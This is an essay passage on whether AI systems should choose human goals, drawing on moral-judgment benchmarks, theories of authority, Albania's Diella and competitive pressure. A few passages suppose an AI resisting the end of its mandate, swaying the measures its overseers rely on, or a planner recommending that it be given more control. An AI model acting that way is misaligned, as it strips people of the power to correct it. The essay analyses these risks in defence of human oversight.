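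Chang's *Three Dogmas of Normativity* contrasts this "Activist" view with the more common "Passivist" one. On the common view, as she describes it in *Hard Choices*, being rational only means recognising reasons and responding to them, so a machine that recognises reasons better than people do could in principle take over all the deciding. But if being rational also means creating some of one's own reasons, people would still have that part to do. An AI system with a will of its own could perhaps commit itself to exploration, but this wouldn't commit the citizens.

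*An internalist approach to hard choices* (2024) offers a rival account based on desires alone. A choice is hard when a person's desires have several dimensions and she accepts more than one way of combining them, so that more than one ranking is permissible. Suppose the medical project scores 8 for security and 3 for adventure, while exploration scores 3 and 9. If security gets a share *w* of the weight and adventure gets the rest, the medical project comes out ahead when

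8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) > 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

which means *w* > 0.55, approximately. If the citizens consider any *w* between 0.4 and 0.7 acceptable, they can acceptably rank the projects either way. Raising the medical project's security score to 8.5 only moves the threshold to about 0.52, so the choice stays hard after the improvement, just as in Chang's argument but without a fourth relation. On this account, a person resolves the choice by moderating how strongly she wants each thing. An AI system could calculate the threshold for her, but that wouldn't change what she wants.

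It is unclear how this applies to a whole country. Chang describes commitment as something a person does alone, without needing anyone else to recognise it. If 51% of citizens vote for exploration, the vote settles what the country will do, but the other 49% may not have committed to it.

The commitment view also doesn't show that a country would be making a mistake by letting AI pick. Chang says that people can also *drift* into an option, for example because it is the easiest or would please their parents, and she considers this rational when the options are on a par. A country that accepted the adviser's pick out of convenience would be drifting. Its project would be no worse than the one it gave up. The country would not have made the end its own, but its citizens might still commit to it later, as people sometimes do with jobs they drifted into.

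So premise 2 is too strong on all four views if the AI system is choosing for people, because there is always something that it could get right or wrong. Each view also leaves something that greater skill alone wouldn't provide. For the imaginary country, these would be:

| View | What AI could do better | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Reason serves existing desires (Hume, Williams) | Find out what the citizens already care about, correct their factual mistakes and spot conflicts between their ends | Find a correct answer to disagreements that remain once everyone has the facts right |
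| Some ends are right whatever anyone wants (moral realism) | Discover which project matters more | Show that it is right to citizens who can't assess its reasons |
| The right end is what people would want if better informed (Railton, Smith, Yudkowsky) | Estimate what informed citizens would choose | Give a single answer if their informed selves would disagree |
| People make some ends their own (Frankfurt, Chang) | Rule out worse projects and supply missing facts | Care about a project, or commit to it, on the citizens' behalf |

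## Tests of AI moral judgment and the case for deferring to it

An AI system would need good moral judgment to give the imaginary country better advice about its ends than the citizens give themselves. Researchers have tested language models for such judgment in several ways. Most of the tests show which answers people prefer, which is much easier to measure than which answers are correct.

### Which advice people prefer

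In Alan Turing's famous test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In a moral version proposed in 2000, judges compare a computer's answers to moral questions with a person's, and the computer passes if they rate its answers at least as highly. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). For each of ten acts, from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, they paired GPT-4's explanation of why the act was or wasn't wrong with the best explanation they could find among answers from 68 undergraduates. 286 American adults compared the explanations without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

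They favoured GPT-4 on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, intelligence and trustworthiness, but saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. They also agreed with GPT-4's answers somewhat more often than the student's, with an average score of −2.1 on a scale from −10 (always GPT-4) to 10 (always the student). Someone who sided with GPT-4 six times and with the student four times would score −2.

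Once participants knew that a computer had written half the answers, 80% of them could pick out its answers more often than not. Many mentioned word choice and length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. The student and GPT-4 both condemned the armed robbery, so in that case participants were comparing explanations of a verdict that hardly anyone disputes.

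Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) used harder questions, from a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The two did not differ significantly in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution because the questions are so difficult.

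Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used twenty dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4 came out. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model to reduce the effect of style. Laypeople chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time and business students 51.3%. Eleven academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but the group was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

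In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before they had seen any advice. The share fell to 53.2% among people who saw both pieces of advice with labels, and to 46.3% among those who saw them without labels. So people's reluctance to take moral advice from AI depends a good deal on whether they have read any of it.

A related experiment, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared models with the public on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People spared law-abiding pedestrians over others roughly 70% of the time (a measured preference of 0.4), while most GPT-4o models did so about 90% of the time (0.8). The models may have been following the majority view and leaving out the disagreement. If so, their answers could differ from the public's even with exact information about what people think.

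None of these results shows that the advice was right. Advice can be popular because it is well written, or because it tells people what they hoped to hear.

### Grading the reasoning

Another approach is to have experts say what good moral reasoning should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might be that an answer identifies everyone affected. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

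The benchmark deliberately doesn't grade the verdict. This is sensible for dilemmas with more than one defensible answer, but it means that a high score can't show that a model chose the right one. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in thirty cases, the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. The 2025 models satisfied, on average, about four fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but they satisfied fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations against each other.

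In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the low scores came largely from how the experts had worded their criteria. When they asked models to write criteria instead of answers, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of what the experts had listed, while its answers to the same cases scored 71%. After they had models rewrite the 44% of the experts' criteria that broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

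This makes the original pessimism hard to defend, but it isn't strong evidence of good judgment either. Models did both the rewriting and the grading. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the revised test, above Claude Sonnet 4's 84.2. It seems more likely that the test mostly rewards mentioning the standard considerations than that Gemma is an excellent moral reasoner. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody has given people the same task, so we don't know what a human-level score would be.

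In real situations, people have to work out which facts are relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with nearly 600 people comparing answers from six models with answers from laypeople. In the first, which used scenarios from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the laypeople. The second used new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models then did worse than the laypeople at identifying what mattered.

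The differences were moderate. Kilov and colleagues estimated a strength *β* for each system, with laypeople at 0, such that raters prefer the system's answer to a layperson's with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had a *β* of 0.33 for identifying what mattered, so raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a *β* of −0.35, or about 41%. Those models are now well out of date, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for assessing current systems.

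The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and raters didn't prefer them to laypeople's on any of the five questions. Philosophers may be no better than other people at everyday moral problems, or they may be better and the raters couldn't tell. If the raters couldn't tell, such ratings can't be used to identify moral expertise in an AI system either.

### Catching contradictions

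Researchers can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If it answers yes to a question and no when the same question is reworded, one of the answers must be wrong.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem to GPT-4o 1,000 times. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Of GPT-4o's answers, 41.5% were to pull the lever, 30.7% were not to, and the rest were unclear. Two people who each asked once would get opposite advice about a quarter of the time. Another model, o1-mini, favored pulling the lever in 99.2% of its answers. But when the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, 40% of o1-mini's answers favored pushing him and 19% opposed it, while none of GPT-4o's answers favored it.

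Models' moral judgments also depend on how a question is worded. PsyPost reports a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder in which models favoured inaction even more than people do. Unlike people, the models were also biased towards one of the two answers "yes" and "no". A model biased towards "no" might give that answer both to "Should I tell her?" and to "Should I keep it from her?" Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

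Contradictions put a lower limit on how often a model is wrong. Suppose researchers ask 100 moral questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and the model contradicts itself on 30 of them. If every question has one right answer, at least one of the model's two answers to each of those 30 questions is wrong, so at least 15% of its 200 answers are wrong. If the model never contradicted itself, the limit would be zero, but it could still be wrong every time. These tests can therefore show that a model judges badly, but passing them doesn't show that it judges well.

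### The artificial moral advisor

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed an AI that would give people moral advice, before language models could give useful advice. The advisor's main attraction is consistency. They started from the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Their advisor would share the last three qualities but take account of each user's own principles, so two people with different principles could get different advice.

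Suppose Anna tells the advisor that her charity money should help as many people as possible. The advisor points out that she gives £200 a year to a donkey sanctuary. She could stop giving to the sanctuary, or decide that animals matter to her too and change her principle. Philosophers call the result of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together *reflective equilibrium*. Giubilini and Savulescu expect their advisor to help people reach it, and argue that this would strengthen people's moral autonomy.

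An advisor that works only from Anna's principles could make her more consistent, but either change would do that, so it has no reason to recommend one over the other. It improves how she applies her ends and leaves the choice of ends to her.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of work. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of twelve models in which prompts based on explicit values or ethical theories made their answers more accurate and coherent. *MoReBench* includes 150 further cases in which models had to reason within a given theory. The models averaged about 66% for Kant's ethics of duty, 65% for utilitarianism, and 57% for a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. The quality of the advice may therefore depend on which principles a user holds.

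An AI that takes its users' ends as given would also serve bad ends. If a landlord sincerely believes that people of one religion deserve worse flats, it would help the landlord discriminate more consistently. Its designers could forbid this, but then some of the ends would come from the designers.

Giubilini and Savulescu also want the advisor to remove biases and prejudices from people's intuitions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, similarly want AI to correct moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. Ignorance is fairly easy to recognise here, for example when a committee is wrong about how long a patient is likely to live. But people disagree about whether preferring younger patients is a bias. Some consider it unfair and others consider it the fairest rule available, so an advisor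 that corrected for it would be taking a side.

### Why moral deference seems worse

People could also let an AI system judge which goals are worth pursuing. In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Falk quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who thinks language models already reason about morality far better than the average person because they have learned from so many more books and experiences. If he is right, people might do better to *defer*, which means adopting a judgment because it is someone else's, without checking the reasons themselves.

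Suppose a doctor tells Anna that her grandmother has six months to live. Anna believes it, although she couldn't read the scans herself. Then an AI adviser tells her she ought to keep this from her grandmother. Anna does so, and when her brother asks why, she can only say that the adviser said it was right. Most people would find deferring to the adviser in this way much stranger than believing the doctor.

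The philosopher Alison Hills attributes this to the importance of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in similar cases. Anna doesn't understand the reasons for the answer she was given, so she won't know what to do if her grandmother asks her directly. Hills also thinks acting well involves responding to the reasons that make an act right, and Anna is responding only to the adviser.

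Another concern is responsibility, since Anna must still justify deceiving her grandmother even if the adviser recommended it. A friend who gave the same advice could share the blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. An adviser may be able to give the right advice without caring about the grandmother, but people often trust a friend's moral advice partly because the friend cares.

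Defenders of deference have good replies. Moral understanding is valuable, but the grandmother's stake in the decision matters more than Anna's moral development. David Enoch argues that when someone else is more reliable, refusing to defer exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. If Anna would get such decisions right 70% of the time and the adviser 90%, relying on herself triples the risk of a wrong decision. People already defer on moral questions, for example when they know they are too angry or have too much money at stake to judge fairly. Anna can also ask a language model for its reasons, so she can act on its advice today and try to understand it afterwards.

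I find Enoch's argument hard to resist if the 90% is known. Sarah McGrath questions how anyone could know it. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but checking a supposed moral expert's judgments already takes moral judgment. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes the related point that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, and that this assumption needs a defence.

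### The problem of calibration

To decide how far to trust the adviser, Anna could compare its past verdicts with her own. If each question has one right answer out of two, the formula for a judge and a panel of experts applies here too. When Anna is right with probability *h* and the adviser with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

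If Anna is right 80% of the time and the adviser 95%, they agree on 77% of questions. Swapping their accuracies leaves that figure unchanged, and the same holds for any other pair of accuracies. So nobody can tell from their record of agreement, however long, which of them is the better judge.

Surprisingly, a third judge can help. Let *x* = 2*a* − 1 measure a judge's skill, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect judgment gives 1. If two judges agree with probability *A*, the formula above becomes

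2*A* − 1 = *x*₁*x*₂

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown skills. Suppose Anna's brother answers the same questions:

| Pair | Agreement (*A*) | 2*A* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and the adviser | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anna and her brother | 65% | 0.30 |
| The adviser and her brother | 72.5% | 0.45 |

Multiplying the two products that involve the adviser and dividing by the third gives the square of its skill, 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81. Its skill is therefore 0.9, which means it is right 95% of the time. The same method gives 80% for Anna and 75% for her brother. The method doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, but it does assume that the judges are right more often than they are wrong.

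This is the best case for using agreement among rival methods as a check, but it depends heavily on the methods making their mistakes independently. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts and so could only approximate what that ethicist would say. If Anna's adviser had learned to copy her perfectly, they would agree on everything, and the calculation would imply that both were always right.

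Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share many of people's mistakes. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, an adviser trained on that society's books would agree with most citizens. The calculation would rate the adviser and those citizens highly and the abolitionist poorly. It works better for mistakes that individuals make on their own than for mistakes shared by a whole society, where it works worst.

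Hindsight is another partial check. If the adviser predicts that the grandmother would rather not know, Anna may later find out whether the prediction was right. This tests the adviser's grasp of facts and feelings, which matter in most moral decisions. Hindsight is less useful for ultimate ends, because a big choice can change the standards people later use to judge it.

Researchers could also train a model only on texts written before 1800 and see whether it condemned practices that people defended then and reject now. If it did so for good reasons, and not by repeating critics of the time, that would be some evidence that its way of reasoning can correct a society's errors. But researchers would be judging the model's answers against today's moral opinions, and they have no comparable standard for the errors that people still make.

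Anna can benefit from the adviser without settling which of them is better. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 32, and those will include 16 of Anna's 20 mistakes. She can think harder about those 32 and make up her own mind. The adviser makes the other four mistakes too, so nothing will prompt her to reconsider them. The more the adviser has learned from people like her, the more mistakes they will share.

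## The right to set goals, apart from skill at setting them

Even if someone solved the calibration problem and everyone could see that AI systems judge goals better than people do, whether the systems were entitled to set goals would depend on where the right to decide comes from. That source may differ for a patient, a hospital and a country.

### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best should therefore be in charge. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at recognizing them. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A boss has *authority*, the moral power to give people a duty by telling them what to do. A doctor knows more medicine than her patient, but her right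 to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Most people have never consented to the government they live under, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund thinks any justification for that authority must be acceptable from every *qualified* point of view. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race may rule the others, but a view can be false and still qualify. Suppose one religion is true. If knowing best gave people the right to rule, its followers could rule everyone who sincerely doubts them.

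The imaginary country's AI adviser could try to claim authority in three steps:

1. Either longer lives or exploration is the better project.
2. The adviser knows which one.
3. So the adviser may choose, and the citizens must pay for its choice.

Estlund can accept the first two steps, but the third doesn't follow from them. A citizen may doubt that any machine knows which ends matter most. Even if she is wrong, her doubt doesn't make her crazy or vicious, so the adviser's expertise can't justify letting it rule her.

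This argument depends on the doubt being reasonable. It would be hard to keep doubting a system that had scheduled a hospital's operations better than people for twenty years. Doubts about ultimate goals should last much longer, because no existing test can show who judges them best.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied that majorities boss people around too. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he gives the example of economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff and so protect the consumers who would have paid it. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

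Estlund argues that democracy's authority depends partly on how well it decides, not on numbers, or on fairness alone. If fairness were enough, a coin toss would do as well as an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner he believes innocent, because a proper trial has authority even when the jury gets it wrong. It wouldn't have that authority if juries decided at random. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, but it only has to be the most accurate of the methods that every qualified point of view could accept, even if other methods are more accurate.

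Estlund's explanation of why people must obey may support obeying the AI adviser, though. Suppose you owe me a favour and I need help cleaning my garage. Estlund thinks you would be wrong to refuse to work under my direction, and that a wrongful refusal wouldn't free you from the duty. He calls this *normative consent* and argues that citizens owe it to democracy because just laws matter so much. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that, by the same reasoning, people would owe their consent to whichever procedure makes more just decisions. If an AI system would clearly save many more lives than a vote, refusing to authorise it might be wrong. Estlund could answer that a qualified citizen may still doubt the system, so much depends on how good the evidence for it is.

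### When following orders helps people do what they should

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". On his account, authority is a service to the people under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his main test, the *normal justification thesis*. Under this test, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working from those reasons yourself.

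Raz adds an *independence condition*, which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it is still better that he chooses his own. Placani's *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* discusses a further condition, that people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate.

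The hospital board already has reasons to treat patients quickly and to put the sickest first. If the AI planning service's schedules do this better than the board's own, the service passes Raz's main test. Patients gain nothing from the board's independence, so the second condition is met. The board can also compare waiting times and deaths before and after adopting the schedules. Raz's account therefore supports following the service's schedules.

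It gives much less support if the service decides whether the hospital should spend more on children's medicine or on care for the dying. Board members may disagree about what their reasons are, so they can't easily tell whether the service helps them act on those reasons. The community may also have an interest in making this choice itself.

Raz gives no formula for when deciding for oneself matters more, but a simple one shows what is at stake. Let *h* be the chance that Anna decides well, *a* the adviser's chance, *L* the loss from a bad decision, and *d* the value of deciding for herself. Following the adviser is better when

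(*a* − *h*)*L* > *d*

Say Anna is right 80% of the time and the adviser 95%. If a bad birthday present does 10 units of harm and choosing it herself is worth 5, the adviser's advantage is worth only 1.5, so she should choose the present. If she is choosing the dose of her grandmother's medicine and a mistake does 1,000 units of harm, the advantage is worth 150 and she should follow the adviser. Higher stakes don't always make following the adviser the better choice, because *d*, the value of choosing for oneself, can rise with them. A bad marriage is a disaster, but few people would want anyone else to choose their spouse.

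Raz's account justifies authority separately for each person and subject. An adviser may have authority over a novice's investments but not over an expert's, and setting good medical schedules doesn't give an adviser authority over schools. So even an AI that is excellent at setting goals wouldn't gain a general right to set everyone's goals.

Some philosophers think Raz's test allows too much. Stephen Darwall describes a financial adviser whose instructions would make her client richer. The client would be foolish to ignore them, but he doesn't owe her obedience, and she can't demand it. Scott Hershovitz objects that the test doesn't rule out a rational and expert dictator, and *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this objection stronger than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may decide. Raz replies to Darwall that a duty to follow directives needn't be owed to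 whoever issues them. That reply helps his theory, but it also means an AI system could pass his test without having any right to be obeyed.

### Decisions whose grounds people can't follow

The philosopher John Danaher worries about "algocracy", in which algorithms shape or make public decisions. Even if the decisions are good, people may be unable to take part in them or understand the reasons for them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when nobody can give comprehensible reasons for them.

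In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) separates two versions of the problem. In the first, people lack access to the reasoning, as with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept its workings secret, so when the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in 2016, the court required warnings about its limits and let it inform sentences but not determine them. Disclosure or better tools could solve this kind of problem. In the second, people have full access to the reasoning but no human could follow it. Rost considers this the deeper threat to legitimacy, because simplifying the reasoning until people could follow it might remove the system's advantage.

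The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that a good result isn't enough. Justifying a decision shows that it was acceptable, but people also have to care how the powerful reached it and whether they had the authority to make it.

Not all legitimate decisions come with reasons. In many countries juries give none for their verdicts, and voters can't be required to defend their votes. People accept the results because they understand the procedure and can appeal a verdict or vote again. An AI goal-setter whose reasoning is hard to follow might be acceptable on similar terms, provided people could actually understand the procedure and challenge the result. However, they will find it hard to appeal if they can't tell what went wrong.

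### Those who live with the results

Perhaps the right to set a goal requires having a stake in it, even if it doesn't always require understanding. On this view, the citizens should choose their country's project because they will pay for it and live with it. Lazar comes close to this in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), where he argues that people aren't collectively self-determining if those with power over them lack the authority to use it. The political philosopher Anna Stilz gives a more personal reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: when institutions don't reflect people's judgments and priorities, parts of their own lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp.

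This principle requires more than a human decision-maker. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, but they are a small number of people at one company, and the results may affect billions. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI laboratories consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such disruptive technology. Keeping a person in charge doesn't answer that question. If the right to decide comes from having a stake, an employee with no public mandate has little more claim to decide for the public than a machine has.

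As one remedy, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public help write the principles that govern an AI system. This would give citizens a say in the criteria for the system's choices, but the criteria may settle few of those choices, as with systems that generate their own goals.

The principle is also hard to apply to people who can't take part. A choice between medicine and exploration affects children and people not yet born, so somebody has to choose for them. If AI systems come to have interests of their own, the results would affect them too, which could entitle them to a say regardless of their skill. That stake would also be a reason not to let them decide alone, just as a trustee usually shouldn't decide matters in which she has a personal interest.

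### What refusing costs, and what consent can do

David Enoch's point that refusing to defer can put other people at risk applies to institutions too. Suppose a board's research programmes would save 1,000 lives a year and an AI system's would save 1,200. If the board keeps the decision for itself, 200 more people die each year, and they might reasonably ask why it matters so much who decides.

Estlund's argument shows that the system has no right to take over the budget, but the board may still hand it over, and may even have a strong duty to do so. A patient who consents to surgery doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy. Similarly, people can authorise an AI system to choose goals, as long as they have the right to make those choices themselves and their consent is genuine.

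Genuine consent requires more than continued use. David Hume compared the subjects of a state to a man who was carried aboard a ship and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board doesn't mean that he accepts the captain's authority. Similarly, if a hospital can no longer operate without its AI planner, its yearly renewal of the contract is weak evidence that it wants the planner to set the hospital's priorities.

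People already delegate the choice of goals as well as means. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and in 2012 the Federal Reserve decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation. A trustee managing a child's money does something similar when she decides what counts as a good education for the child. Both hold a *standing mandate*, a lasting authorisation to choose goals within stated limits. For an AI system, the limits would cover scope, budget and time.

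Rost thinks central banks remain accountable because they publish their minutes, testify to legislators and depend on politicians for appointments. One check can catch what another misses. If each misses 20% of bad decisions, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% get past all three. But if three checks on an AI system all rely on its own account of what it did, they could miss the same 20%. Rost expects checks to fail together like this when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because it could also influence the measures they use to judge it. The analogy with central banks therefore works well only for AI systems that people can still assess independently.

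### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and keep them free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

Diella has less power than its ministerial title suggests. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that Rama has also said his government is giving Diella responsibility only for processing data quickly, not for governing or making final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Albania's constitution allows only people who could be elected to parliament to become ministers, so the title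 seems to be symbolic.

The opposition also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled fraud: "The programmer?" Prosecutors have since placed the director of the agency that built Diella and a deputy under house arrest. Digi24 reports that the accusations range from rigging tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a businessman. These accusations against people don't show that Diella picked a wrong winner, but they do show why it matters who controls a supposedly incorruptible machine. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

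Diella's face and voice came from the actress Anila Bisha, who agreed to their use for a chatbot on a government website. She has sued, saying that the government kept using them after her contract ended in December 2025 and for a purpose she never accepted. The government considers the lawsuit absurd but welcomes a court ruling, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. If she is right, the government treated her permission for one limited task as permission for a much larger one without asking her. A mandate for setting goals could be extended in the same way.

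Albania gave a machine the title of minister, but people still make the decisions, according to Rama. An arrangement in which people held the titles while a machine made most of the choices would attract much less attention.

### Which powers people could take back

The Roman Republic had an early form of revocable mandate. In an emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed with full authority for at most six months. The dictator's job was to preserve the existing order, not to change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost says the arrangement worked because Roman society could hold dictators to their promise to step down. Later emergency powers have often stayed in force after the emergency ended.

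A time limit lets people take back authority, but it doesn't undo what someone has done with it. The imaginary country could dismiss its adviser after ten years and still have a fleet of submarines and no money for medicine. So people need to know both whether they can end the mandate and whether they can reverse the decisions made under it.

| Power | Can people delegate it? | What they need in order to recover it |
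|---|---|---|
| Choosing subgoals, such as an operating schedule | Yes | Limits on the means, and someone able to check the results |
| Choosing projects within a budget | Yes, under a standing mandate | An end date, and people or another system able to take over |
| Making a vague end more exact, such as a 2% inflation target | Yes | The right to reject the new definition |
| Starting something irreversible | Only with approval case by case | Nothing would be enough, so the check has to come first |
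| Deciding who may change or end the mandate | No | Only the new holder could give it back |

A legal right to end a system's mandate is of little use if the system can resist, or if nobody is left who knows how to do its work. The power to pause matters because, as long as OpenAI's leaders can stop a system, they can correct other things they have delegated to it. If they delegated that power too, they would have to persuade the system to give it back.

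A benevolent system might agree to do so. But the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. The citizens would keep their other freedoms only as long as the system let them. John Locke argued that consent can't give a ruler the power to enslave his subjects, and permanently transferring the right to revise all mandates comes close to that. Even a unanimous vote for the transfer would bind people born later, who had no chance to refuse.

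## How goal-setting can pass to AI without a decision to hand it over

People could stop setting goals without anyone proposing it, even while they keep the formal right to decide. They could debate and oppose a vote to give up the power over mandates, but this change would not need a vote. Companies may replace the people who set priorities with AI because waiting for them costs too much. People may take so much advice from AI systems that they stop forming their own views. AI systems may also change what people want, so that people still choose, but pursue ends they picked up from a machine.

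### Competition

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* distinguishes tools, which only answer questions, from agents, which also act. A tool needs a person to act on its answers, and that person becomes the slowest part of the process. If she accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, improving the software can at most double its speed. A firm therefore gains more by removing her as the software improves.

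Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can learn when acting doesn't help and give advice instead, so it should never do worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If an organisation asks a planner how best to use its resources, the planner is one of those resources, and the best plan may put the planner in charge of more.

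Chess is an example of this pressure. When grandmasters began playing with computer help, they chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people's remaining role was to prepare openings.

But nobody in these games let the program decide what to play for. Trading firms, too, give their programs wide freedom within strict limits, and the aim is still to make money. These examples show people losing control of the means. Drexler would reply that strategy is slow anyway, so a firm loses little by waiting for a person to decide.

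That reply gets weaker as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a laboratory takes 5 days to choose a project and 95 days to carry it out. Letting AI choose instantly would save 5% of the time. If agents cut the 95 days to 5, choosing would take half the time, and letting AI do it instantly would double the number of projects. The laboratory could choose its next project while the current one runs, but only if the choice doesn't depend on its results.

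### What a human goal-setter is worth to a company

Let *g* be how much more a person's choices earn each year than an AI system's would, and *a* the extra value of having a person answer for them, for instance because customers or courts expect it. Let *w* be her salary, *d* the number of days a year the company waits for her, and *k* the cost of each day. A company that cares only about money prefers her to AI choosing alone if

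*g* + *a* > *w* + *dk*

Suppose a manager at a toy company decides which toys to develop. Her choices earn £300,000 more than an AI system's would, and having her accountable for them is worth another £100,000. She costs £150,000, and waiting for her decisions takes 20 days at £5,000 a day. The company keeps her because the total benefit of £400,000 exceeds the total cost of £250,000.

Some years later the AI system chooses as well as she does, and faster production has doubled the cost of a day's delay. The left side has fallen to £100,000 and the right side has risen to £350,000. But the company could instead pay someone £30,000 to sign whatever the system picks, with no delay. If the public can't tell whether the person signing made the choice, the signature is still worth £100,000.

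| | Gain at first, compared with AI choosing alone | Gain later |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses | £150,000 | −£250,000 |
| AI chooses and a person signs | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| AI chooses alone | £0 | £0 |

So the company ends up with a manager who signs off on goals that an AI has set. This can happen without anyone there deciding that people should stop choosing toys. When the manager retires, the company only has to hire a cheaper successor with less time for each decision. Gwern sees signs of a similar change in the American drone programme, where pressure of work was leading human overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny.

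The claim that companies do better when they let AI set priorities is still conjecture, and whether it holds depends mostly on *g*. In Anthropic's test, its models seldom improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already good. *g* could also stay high because, if every toy company uses the same model, they may all develop similar toys, which would make a person who chooses differently more valuable. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

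### Deference and lost practice

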